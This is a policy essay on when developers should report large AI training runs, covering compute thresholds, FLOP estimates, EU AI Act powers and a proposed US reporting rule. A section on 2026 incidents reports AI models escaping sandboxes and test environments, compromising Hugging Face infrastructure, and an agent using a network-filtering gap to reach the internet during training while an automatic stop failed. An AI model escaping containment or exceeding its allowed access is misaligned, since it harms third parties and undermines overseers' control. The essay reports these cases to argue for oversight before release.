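# When to Report an AI Training Run: Before It Starts, When It Crosses a Compute Threshold, or After It Ends

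## Training runs, compute thresholds and the three moments for a report

Governments have begun to ask for reports on the largest AI training runs, the computations that produce new AI models. In the European Union, a company must notify the European Commission when training a general-purpose model takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and rules in the United States have used a threshold ten times as high. Any such rule has to specify whether the company reports when it plans the run, when the run has used a set amount of computation, or when the run has ended. An earlier report gives officials more time to act but relies on estimates instead of measurements.

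The companies involved are developers ("providers" in EU law), who train the models, and cloud providers, who rent computing hardware to developers.

### What happens in a training run

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure called the architecture. As Heim and Koessler explain in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), the model learns during training by repeatedly adjusting its parameters in response to a large amount of data. For a language model, the data is mostly text, cut into short pieces called tokens. The model predicts the next token, and the software measures the error and slightly adjusts the parameters to make the same error less likely. A training run is all of this computation, whether it happens in one stretch or in stages.

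Training usually has two main stages. Pre-training, the large first run, uses a great deal of data to build the model's general abilities. Post-training then refines the model. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes one form of post-training, reinforcement learning, as the stage that teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant.

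Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). FLOP is easily confused with FLOP/s, or operations per second, which measures how fast a chip works. Heim and Koessler give the example of NVIDIA's A100, an AI chip with a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed. At that rate, a single A100 would need about 10,000 years to reach 10^26 FLOP.

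So developers divide the work among thousands of chips. The chips have to exchange results constantly, so they usually sit together in one high-performance cluster, in a large data centre that draws a lot of power (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). Meta used 16,384 of NVIDIA's newer H100 chips to train Llama 3.1 405B, and xAI had a cluster of 100,000 by July 2024. Even so, a leading run usually takes two to four months, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, some piece of hardware fails about every half hour, so developers regularly save checkpoints, copies of the partly trained model from which they can resume. They can also test a checkpoint while training continues.

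### Two ways to estimate the total

The first formula starts from the design of the model:

C = 6 × parameters × tokens

C is training compute. The 6 comes from the two halves of a training step. Running a token forward through the model takes about two operations for each parameter, and the backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, takes about four. In its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission explains who must comply with the AI Act's rules on such models, and an annex works through several real cases. One is a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

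6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

The formula leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the texts, but the resulting error can be small. For Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues got 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP with the short formula and 4.06 × 10^25 with a detailed calculation, a gap of about 6%. Models known as mixtures of experts use only some of their parameters for each token, so only those active parameters count in the formula.

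The second formula starts from the hardware:

C = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the training job achieves. Erben and colleagues give a typical range of 20% to 60%. It is below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or for an earlier step to finish.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 50,000 H100 chips for 90 days. Each chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s (989 TFLOP/s), and the job achieves 40% utilisation. Call this the example run. Its total comes out as follows:

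- per second: 50,000 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.40 ≈ 2.0 × 10^19 FLOP
- per day, of 86,400 seconds: about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP
- over 90 days: about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP

That is roughly four times the compute of Llama 3.1 405B, and the run passes both 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP well before it ends. By the first formula, a model with one trillion parameters, all of them active, would reach the same total after training on about 26 trillion tokens.

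Utilisation is the uncertain number in this estimate. The example run would use 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP at 20% utilisation and 2.3 × 10^26 at 60%. A developer who has booked the chips and fixed the dates, but has not yet measured utilisation, can be sure of passing 10^25 FLOP but not 10^26.

The peak speed in the formula has to match the number format the job uses, because chips work faster on less precise numbers. An H100 roughly doubles its peak speed when it moves from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. It lets developers choose their method, provided that in their best judgement the estimate is accurate to within 30%. Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware formula for regulation because it reveals little about the model's design and an outsider can check parts of it. They cite earlier work in which the two methods differed by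 at most a factor of two.

### Why the law counts operations

A regulator would rather know how dangerous a model is than how much computation went into training it, but nobody can test a model before it exists. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts. Heim and Koessler list other advantages: compute is easy to calculate, a cloud provider can check it without seeing trade secrets, and it rises with cost, so a threshold mostly spares small companies. Compute is also somewhat related to capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between pre-training compute and how well a model predicts text, and better prediction tends to go with greater capability.

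A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk. The law firm Steptoe reports in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* that amendments that took effect in July 2026 left the duties for general-purpose models in place. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations in October 2023. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's SB 53 uses the same number.

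Heim and Koessler would use a compute threshold only as a first filter, to pick out models for notification and testing. The test results would then determine the choice of safeguards. There are good reasons to limit thresholds to this role, and some have become stronger since they wrote.

Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pre-training compute and exclude post-training, partly because fine-tuning usually added only around 1% to the total. Yet they also cited estimates that post-training could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Erben and colleagues later reported that the Chinese company DeepSeek had spent about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on post-training. EU law counts both stages, which now looks safer, though even a complete count will understate how much a small amount of well-aimed post-training can improve a model.

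Efficiency is the bigger problem. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from the research group Epoch AI, describes software progress as a fall in the training compute needed for a given level of capability. The standard estimate, based on data from 2012 to 2023, is a threefold fall each year. At that pace, an ability that took 10^26 FLOP would take about 1.1 × 10^25 two years later. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places many tests on one scale, estimates a rate that is higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, analyzes models from 2023 to 2025 and puts the fall at 16- to 60-fold a year. That figure includes post-training and depends on a line fitted through the most efficient models, so it is best read as a high estimate.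 If even its lower end is right, the same ability would take only about 4 × 10^23 FLOP after two years, far below either threshold.

According to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Vladimir Nesov, replying to a forum post by backslashN in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), pointed out that "most" is consistent with the largest Claude models having used more. Still, McCandlish concluded that a threshold of 10^26 alone can miss capable models, and since June Anthropic has proposed 10^25 for large developers.

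In 2025, Erben and colleagues had recommended the opposite, raising the EU threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, because the lower figure would catch too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They assumed that the compute of leading runs was growing faster than efficiency, and Anthropic's disclosure weakens that assumption for at least one leading developer. Their concern about the number of models still applies, however. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the EU threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to an update. If the aim is to see the most capable models, the case for the lower figure is now stronger, although it would cover more models. With either figure, regulators still need to decide what triggers a report.

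### Three triggers and two possible reporters

The earliest report is a planning notice, required when a developer intends to carry out a training run above the threshold. Only the developer knows that intention and the planned size of the model and its data. A cloud provider that has reserved, say, 50,000 linked chips for a customer for three months can calculate the maximum computation those chips could perform. But it cannot tell from the booking whether the customer will train one large model, train several small ones, or run a finished model for the public.

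A crossing notice comes later, when the compute already used passes the threshold. The developer can get the figure from its own training logs. A cloud provider can help more at this stage because it already collects usage data for billing and performance monitoring. Erben and colleagues suggest that using tens of thousands of chips on a fast network for long enough is itself evidence of a large training run, though they add that such data give only an upper bound on the run's size. If a developer splits its work among several cloud providers, each sees only part of the total, and if it owns its chips, there is no outside cloud provider to file a report.

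A completion report is due when the run ends or when the resulting model is released. Writing it falls almost entirely to the developer, which has the final compute count, the finished model and the test results. A cloud provider can see that the workload has stopped, but not whether the developer finished the run or abandoned it.

Sastry and colleagues list compulsory reporting by both developers and cloud providers among the options open to governments. Executive Order 14110 partly did this by requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained highly capable models on their hardware. The AI Act requires the developer to notify within two weeks of passing the threshold or of the moment when "it becomes known that it will be met". The second condition is a foreknowledge trigger, meaning that the duty begins once the developer knows, or can reasonably foresee, that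 a run will pass the threshold.

### What a developer knows at each stage

A developer's advance knowledge of a model builds up gradually. Erben and colleagues divide model development into six stages and list what the developer knows at each. They inferred much of this because companies keep their methods private, and they warn that the timings vary a good deal between companies. The last column applies their timings to the example run, with day 0 as the first day of training.

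| Stage | Usual timing | What the developer knows | Example run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3–12 months before training | Design ideas, approximate number of parameters, most compute available | Day −365 to day −90 |
| Architectural design | 1–3 months before | Architecture, rough number of parameters, amount of data, preliminary training plan | Day −90 to day −30 |
| Scaling experiments | 2–6 weeks before | Tested architecture and training settings | Day −42 to day −14 |
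| Commitment of resources | Days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration, chips set aside, training software in place | Day −14 to day −1 |
| Start of training | Day 0 | First measurements of compute and utilisation | Day 0 |
| Completion | Usually 2–6 months after the start | Final compute | Day 90 |

During infrastructure planning, the developer knows little beyond the maximum compute it will have. The 50,000 chips of the example run could perform about 6 × 10^26 FLOP in a year at 40% utilisation, but the developer might use that for one run or for twenty. Architectural design provides rough figures for parameters and tokens, so the developer can now use the first formula. In the scaling experiments that follow, the developer trains small versions to predict how the large one will behave. These also show what utilisation to expect, so they can settle whether a run like the example will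 land above or below 10^26. By the time the developer commits its resources, the estimate is firm and the main spending has not begun, which is why Erben and colleagues would put the first notification at that point.

The study is less precise about how long before training that moment falls. Its table of stages gives a range of days to two weeks, while its summary puts sufficient certainty one to three weeks before pre-training and the final decision on compute three to four weeks before. A reporting rule tied to this stage may therefore not give a month's warning.

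From day 0, the developer can measure compute instead of forecasting it. If the example run performs 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP on a typical early day instead of the expected 1.7 × 10^24, the developer can calculate that 90 days at that rate will total only about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. A planning notice can be due at any of the four stages before training, and each later stage gives a better estimate but less warning. A completion report corresponds to the last row of the table. The crossing notice has no row because its date depends on the threshold and the speed of the run.

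## What a regulator can still do at each point

A report on a training run helps a regulator only if it arrives while officials can still act on it. The rule's drafters should therefore list the actions the regulator may want to take before they choose the reporting trigger. The table lists these actions for the example run of 50,000 chips over 90 days.

| Action | Latest useful moment in the example run | Trigger that leaves time |
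|---|---|---|
| Question the plan, attach conditions or refuse it | Before the developer commits its resources, between day −14 and day −1 | Planning notice |
| Require security for the model's parameters | Day 0 | Planning notice |
| Book evaluators and agree on their access | Several weeks before the first test | Planning notice |
| Test checkpoints, inspect security or order a halt | Day 90 | Planning notice, or a crossing notice at a low threshold |
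| Evaluate the finished model or restrict its release | The release date | Any, if a completion report is due before release |
| Order withdrawal | No fixed limit, unless the developer has published the parameters | Any |

Whether a crossing notice comes in time depends on the threshold. At 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP a day, the example run passes 10^25 FLOP on day 5 and 10^26 on day 58. If the developer then has two weeks to file, a notice for the lower threshold arrives by day 19 and leaves at least 71 days for tests and inspections. A notice for the higher threshold may not arrive until day 72, with only 18 days of training left.

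### Before training starts

A developer can change its plan fairly easily until it has set aside chips for the run. Before then, an official can ask what the model is for, which tests the developer will run during training, and what results would make it stop. Developers can also delay large runs. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI held back its largest planned run before it began. The company made that decision itself, but a regulator with the right powers could ask for the same.

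A regulator could also require a written safety argument before a run starts. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The model for this is the safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about risk that other safety-critical industries use. OpenAI calls this an aspiration because new abilities emerge at each level of AI capability, which makes it hard to argue for safety as rigorously as in aviation or nuclear power.

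Security has a firmer deadline. Anyone with a copy of a model's parameters, also called weights, and enough chips can run the model. The developer saves copies, called checkpoints, throughout the run, so there is something valuable to steal long before release. Adding protection later is disruptive. After OpenAI tightened its security in August, a significant number of its workloads stayed paused until the company could move them to upgraded environments. Protection is also difficult to get right. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company used its strongest models to attack its own defences. The models escaped hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated between tasks that OpenAI had meant to isolate.

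Evaluators need notice as well. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the European Commission appoints outside experts to test a model. The Commission can publish a call for applicants, draw on a standing list or directly appoint members of its scientific panel. It must consider an expert's ties to developers, including contracts from at least the previous 12 months, and check the expert's information security. Because developers also hire outside testers, some of the most experienced people may have recent contracts that count against them.

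Erben and colleagues prefer that a planning notice fall due when the developer commits its resources. That probably leaves enough time to ask questions and set test dates, but too little to recruit evaluators from scratch or rebuild a weak security system. A regulator that wants to do either needs earlier notice, unless it already has security rules for every large run and a standing list of evaluators.

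Refusing a run is the most drastic option and requires something close to a licensing power. In the United States, such a power could be challenged under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether model weights count as speech, but would build First Amendment protections into any licensing regime for them.

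### While training continues

Once training is under way, a regulator has a model to test. In 2024, OpenAI gave outside testers snapshots of its o1 models from different stages of training, from early August to mid-September, which shows that outsiders can test unfinished models. The results need careful reading because an unfinished model may lack abilities that post-training will add, and it may not yet have learned to refuse harmful requests. A test can show that a dangerous ability has already appeared, but finding none on day 30 is only weak evidence that the model will have none on day 90. A regulator would therefore want several tests, with dates agreed in advance.

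Officials can use the same weeks to check the developer's security, including who can copy a checkpoint and whether the training environment really has no route to the internet.

The regulator could also order a halt, if the law allows it. The developer can resume from a checkpoint, so a halt need not destroy any work. But an eleven-day halt would lengthen the example run by about an eighth and leave 50,000 chips idle unless the developer had other work for them.

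Governments and companies have already accepted in principle that there may be reason to intervene before the public can use a model. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* described being prepared to pause development, as well as release, if the planned safeguards were not in place. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches its "Critical" capability level, regardless of plans for release.

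Events in 2026 provided some evidence for the principle. In July, OpenAI models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) notes that OpenAI disclosed the incident to European regulators and the public. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks and wrote new procedures. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that, under these procedures, monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the run or evaluation at once.

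On 20 September, another OpenAI model reached the internet, this time from inside a training run. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that the agent found a gap in the network filtering and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. An alert fired about 12 minutes after the first successful query, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but did not. Staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert, roughly five times as long as the August procedure allowed.

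OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and abandoned the model involved. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the safeguards that followed, including frontier training without live internet access. The company also built a central system for stopping jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* says the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also if the system itself fails.

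The 35 seconds start when someone decides to act, so a faster switch would not shorten the delay between an alert and that decision. The figure also covers only jobs in which a model produces output, such as tests and practice attempts in reinforcement learning. It does not measure how quickly OpenAI could halt a pre-training run, in which the model mostly predicts text the developer already has.

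The July incident is better evidence than the September one that harm can precede release, because it damaged another company. But it happened during an evaluation, so a rule that covers only training might not have applied. In September, the agent sent questions to a chatbot during training, and the emergency stop did not work. This was more a failure of containment than a serious harm. Together, the two incidents make a good case for oversight before release.

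They are weaker evidence for relying on a government halt order, because no regulator could have intervened within 15 minutes of the agent's first query. Given notice of the run, officials could have insisted on a tested way of stopping it and a named person with authority to use it. A halt order is better suited to slower problems, such as a worrying checkpoint test or a security weakness the developer has not fixed.

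### After training ends

Evaluators get the best evidence from a finished model because they can examine its final abilities together with the safeguards the developer plans to use. If the results are bad, the regulator can delay the release, limit who has access or require more safeguards.

How much time a regulator has to act after training depends on whether the report is due when the run ends or when the model is released. Developers often use a new model internally before selling it, and OpenAI now requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. A report due at the end of the run can reach officials before either step. If the report is due only at release, staff may already have been using the model for months.

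After release, a regulator can still order withdrawal. This works reasonably well when customers reach the model through the developer's own servers, because the developer can cut off access. It works badly when the developer has published the weights, because the developer loses control of the model at that moment (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). If a developer plans to publish the weights, the regulator can therefore act effectively only before release, and a report triggered by the release would come too late.

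### Notice without power, and power without notice

Knowing about a run does not entitle a regulator to interfere with it. A developer that notifies the Commission under the AI Act can carry on training without waiting for permission. Any further action by the Commission depends on separate powers, which became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026). For models already on the market before August 2025, full enforcement starts a year later, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

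The simplest of these powers is in Article 91 of the Act, which allows the Commission to request documents and information from a developer. As *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) notes, refusing is an offence in its own right, wherever the company has its headquarters. Under Article 101, fines go up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage is the higher figure for turnover above €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

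The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers of these models, describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative. But the requests showed that the office now expected developers to have checked whether their models posed systemic risk, drafted their documentation and appointed a representative. The office asked developers of models with systemic risk extra questions about their additional duties, which include evaluating models, reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and keeping models secure.

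Article 92 also lets the Commission evaluate a model to check compliance or investigate systemic risk. The procedural rules for these evaluations entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. They let the Commission demand as much access to the weights, source code and hosting infrastructure as the developer's own employees have. Evaluators may inspect and change the system's state while they interact with it. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators are doing, which makes it harder for a company to prepare a model for the test.

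After a bad result, the Commission can request under Article 93 that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office may first open a structured dialogue with the developer, and the Commission can make any commitments the developer offers there legally binding.

Article 93 does not mention halting a training run. A lawyer might argue that a pause counts as a measure to reduce risk, but the Commission can request such measures only after an evaluation, which could take longer than the run, has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". In urgent cases, the Commission's procedural rules allow interim measures before formal proceedings begin, if there is a risk of serious damage and a preliminary finding that the developer has broken the Act. The rules describe these measures as "including" keeping a model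 off the market. That wording leaves room for other measures, so an order to stop training is conceivable but would be legally uncertain.

Fines are too slow to replace a quick intervention, because the Commission must give a developer at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings. If it sent them on day 72 of the example run, training would end before the reply was due. EU powers are thus strongest around release, although the notification duty can require a report much earlier. That early notice still lets the AI Office prepare questions and experts for an evaluation.

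In the United States, the duty to report and the power to intervene have come from different laws. Executive Order 14110 based its reporting requirement on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law whose survey provision lets the government compel companies to supply information about industry. Officials could have used such a survey to learn about the plan for the example run, but it would have given them no authority to change the plan or to delay or stop the run.

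The government's intervention against Anthropic in June 2026 rested on export-control law instead. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), published by Foreign Policy In Focus, reports that a letter issued under Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 12 June required Anthropic to shut off two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone. The administration lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards, and the models returned on 1 July.

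The letter proved that the government could take a model off the market within days, but acting so late had drawbacks. The Foreign Policy In Focus article argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable capabilities remained available elsewhere, and thousands of customers who posed no risk also lost access. A similar letter during training might take foreign staff off a project, but it would be a clumsy way to stop a run.

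*Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (Egan, 2026), by a former State Department legal adviser, examined controls that had no legal precedent. By October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described a de facto licensing system built around a pre-release framework that the administration had not published. The same month, the Pentagon official Emil Michael said that export controls could keep AI companies in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). Officials therefore have real power over developers, but its limits are unclear. A reporting rule would be easier to comply with if it stated what officials may do with each report.

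Some American politicians want a more explicit power to stop an AI system. Stan describes a House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, that would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order companies to slow down or shut down a dangerous system. A rival Senate proposal would leave control of the switch with the companies, but Senator Rand Paul blocked it in September. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order on 18 September that directs the state government to pursue a kill switch for the most advanced models, with regular tests. Such a switch may be hard to build because large models run across many data centres designed to survive the failure of any one of them, and the developer may not control them all.

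### How much officials can learn from a plan

A serious objection to all early reporting is that a planning notice describes a model that does not exist. The notice lists the number of chips, an approximate number of parameters and an estimate of compute, none of which officials can test for dangerous abilities. The developer may change the design or cancel the run. A small regulator could spend months on plans that come to nothing while finished models wait for evaluation.

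The objection has become stronger as training methods have changed. Erben and colleagues report that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened. Some newer models gain much of their ability by doing more computation when they answer a question, and others learn from data generated by another model. Frequent updates also make it harder to tell a new model from a revised one. The example run's planned compute, 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, is therefore compatible with a wide range of abilities. Erben and colleagues would still use compute to select the 10 to 20 most advanced models for scrutiny, which is less ambitious than predicting what each one will be able to do.

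This is a good argument against refusing a run because of its size alone. It is a weaker argument against planning notices, because much of what an official needs to check already exists before training, including the data centre, the security system, the procedure for handling alerts and the staff who can stop the job. The September incident at OpenAI came from a gap in network filtering and an automatic stop that failed. An inspector could have looked for both problems without knowing how capable the model would become.

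A useful planning notice would therefore focus on these arrangements and set dates for checkpoint tests, leaving questions about capability until there is a model to examine. The notice also has to match what the regulator can do. An agency with no evaluators and no power to impose conditions would gain little from a notice 30 days before training, and might do better with a completion report due before anyone uses the model.

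## Reporting a plan to train

The fullest attempt so far to write a planning notice into law is a rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in September 2024 and never adopted. The rule set a compute threshold, four filing dates a year, a six-month look-ahead and deadlines for answering officials' questions. It did not define "plan", although the timing of a notice depended on that definition.

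### The order and the proposed rule

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start collecting information from companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" potential dual-use foundation models, according to Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023). These are broadly trained models that could perform well at tasks posing a serious security risk, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. The order's text, in the Federal Register (2023), made the 10^26 threshold provisional and set a lower one, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Each threshold applied to any model that "was trained" with more compute than the threshold amount, and that wording fits a finished model better than a planned one.

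The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, sent companies a first mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. In September it proposed regular filings, mainly to learn which models the defence industry could use and how safe and secure they were. In its Federal Register notice (2024), BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds, and that all or virtually all models then in use had been trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. A rule limited to finished models would therefore have produced almost no reports at first.

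President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before BIS had issued a final rule. In the revocation, which the White House published as *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), he also told advisers to review what agencies had done under the order. A general freeze on new regulations then paused the proposal, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next* explains. The companies' duty to submit safety test results also ended on 20 January, according to IAPP's *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order*.

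The proposal was still at the "final rule stage" in the department's spring 2025 agenda, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, a July 2026 summary, does not list it among the pending, completed or withdrawn rules. That summary covers only trade-related rules, so the omission does not show whether BIS formally withdrew the proposal. BIS had issued no final rule by December 2026, and no developer has to file reports under the proposal.

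A later administration could try again, because BIS drew its survey power from the Defense Production Act through a 2012 order that was not on Trump's list of revoked orders. But some Republicans in Congress objected to using the Act for this purpose, so a new law would be a safer basis.

### How a developer would have filed

A company would have had to file if it "engages in, or plans, within six months, to engage in" a training run of more than 10^26 operations. The same duty would have applied to anyone acquiring or developing a computing cluster with a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second and network links faster than 300 gigabits per second. The 50,000 H100s in the example run have a combined peak speed of 4.9 × 10^19 operations per second at 16-bit precision and about 9.9 × 10^19 at 8-bit. Even the 8-bit figure is just under the cluster threshold, so the developer would have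 had to report only because of the run.

Filings were due by email on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October. Each had to identify the activities planned for the next six months, so a filing on 15 April would cover plans up to 15 October. But the explanatory part of the notice counted the six months from the end of the previous quarter, so the April filing would cover plans only up to 30 September. A run due to start on 10 October would have to be reported in April under the first method, 178 days ahead, but not until July under the second, 87 days ahead. The proposal also left unclear whether a run had to start, finish or pass 10^26 within the six months. A drafter should choose the start, because the regulator is trying to learn of runs before they begin.

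The first email could be very short. BIS would reply with questions about the planned training, the security of the training process and the weights, and the results of red-teaming (structured attempts to find a model's flaws). BIS had no deadline for sending these questions. The developer had 30 calendar days to answer them, 14 days to fix an answer that BIS found incomplete, and seven days to answer any request for clarification. Failure to comply risked a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison, according to Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024). The maximum fine is tiny compared with the cost of running 50,000 chips for three months.

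Once a developer had filed, it had to send a confirmation on any later filing date when it had nothing to report. It could stop after seven confirmations in a row. A developer whose last notice was in July 2027 would send its seventh confirmation in April 2029. These confirmations take little effort, and they are useful because they give officials a specific statement to ask about if a developer confirms that it has no plans and starts a huge run two weeks later. A newcomer that had never filed did not have to confirm anything.

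CCIA (2024), a trade association for technology companies, asked whether a developer had to report again in detail on a model or cluster it had already reported that was still in operation. The rule's explanatory notes allowed a simple message that nothing had changed, but the rule itself provided only for a statement that the company had no reportable activities, which a developer halfway through a long run could not truthfully make. A clearer rule would let developers report either "nothing planned" or "no change since the last report".

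### How much warning the calendar gives

The reporting calendar works well for a run planned far ahead. Suppose the developer of the example run decides on 10 January to start on 1 June. It reports the plan on 15 January, 137 days before the start. If BIS sends its questions the same day, the answers are due by 14 February, 107 days before the start. Any run planned more than six months ahead would first appear in a filing roughly three to six months before it started.

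Suppose the developer decides on 20 April, five days after a filing date, and again starts training on 1 June. Its first report is due on 15 July, 44 days into the run, when the chips have performed about 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Even if BIS sends its questions at once, the answers are not due until 14 August, day 74. If BIS finds them incomplete and objects that day, the corrected answers are due on day 88 of a 90-day run.

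Late decisions like this are probably common. According to Erben and colleagues, developers firmly commit resources between a few days and two weeks before training. Filing dates are about 91 days apart, so if runs start at random times of the year, only about 15% would have a filing date in the two weeks before they start. If developers considered a run planned only after making that commitment, about 85% of large runs would start before anyone had reported them.

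MIRI (2024) warned in its comment on the rule that fixed reporting dates could encourage developers to start risky runs just after a filing. It proposed that developers promptly report any unexpected decision to exceed the threshold, for example within one business week. BIS would then hear of the 20 April decision by 27 April, 35 days before training starts.

Other commenters wanted BIS to be able to request reports outside the schedule. *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the think tank IAPS, recommended this. *Comment on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the youth advocacy group Encode Justice, suggested allowing such requests in the two weeks before or after a large new run. That would help with a run BIS already expects, but BIS cannot ask about one it has never heard of, so the developer has to be responsible for reporting it.

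Industry groups wanted fewer filings. CCIA asked for one or two a year and 60 days to answer questions, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked for one a year. The Chamber argued that each report would need work from lawyers and from the people who manage computing infrastructure, build and test models, and forecast customers' needs. That is a fair complaint about routine paperwork, but less frequent filing would defeat the purpose of a planning notice. With filings only in January and July, a run decided on 20 July and carried out from 1 September to 30 November would first be reported on 15 January, 46 days after it ended.

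A better compromise would be two scheduled filings a year plus a short notice within a week of each new plan. Companies would prepare fewer long reports, and officials would hear about new runs sooner than under the original proposal.

### What counts as a plan

The proposal defined "training run" broadly and also defined "knowledge", a word that appears nowhere else in the proposed section. The definition comes from export-control law, where knowledge includes awareness of a "high probability" that something will happen, as the New York University blog Compliance & Enforcement explains. BIS may have intended to apply that standard to plans, but nothing in the text connects the definition to them.

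A definition of a plan to train must first settle whose intention counts. A research leader may want a run for months before anyone with a budget agrees to it, and if that were enough, developers would have to report every ambitious proposal. Counting only the board's decisions would miss runs at companies where the board approves a yearly budget and leaves the details to executives. The most practical choice is the person with authority to commit the chips. The rule could require each developer to name that person in advance to prevent later disputes about whose decision counted.

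It also matters which parts of a corporate group a reporting rule covers. Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* notes that the proposal covered foreign branches of American companies but did not mention their subsidiaries. A company might therefore have avoided reporting by giving the plan to a foreign subsidiary. A rule can prevent this by treating a plan anywhere in a corporate group as the parent company's plan.

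The date of the first quarterly filing depends on which event is taken as evidence that the plan exists. The table lists the events in an invented but plausible history of the example run and shows when the first filing would follow each one.

| Event | Date | First filing if this event counts as the plan | What the event leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer signs a cloud contract | 1 February | 15 April, 47 days before training | Whether the chips are for one large run, many small ones or serving customers |
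| Board approves the budget | 10 March | 15 April, 47 days before training | The size of each run, if the budget covers several |
| Executives approve the final training plan | 20 April | 15 July, day 44 of training | Little, except whether the run will go ahead |
| Staff reserve the chips for this job | 20 May | 15 July, day 44 of training | Very little |

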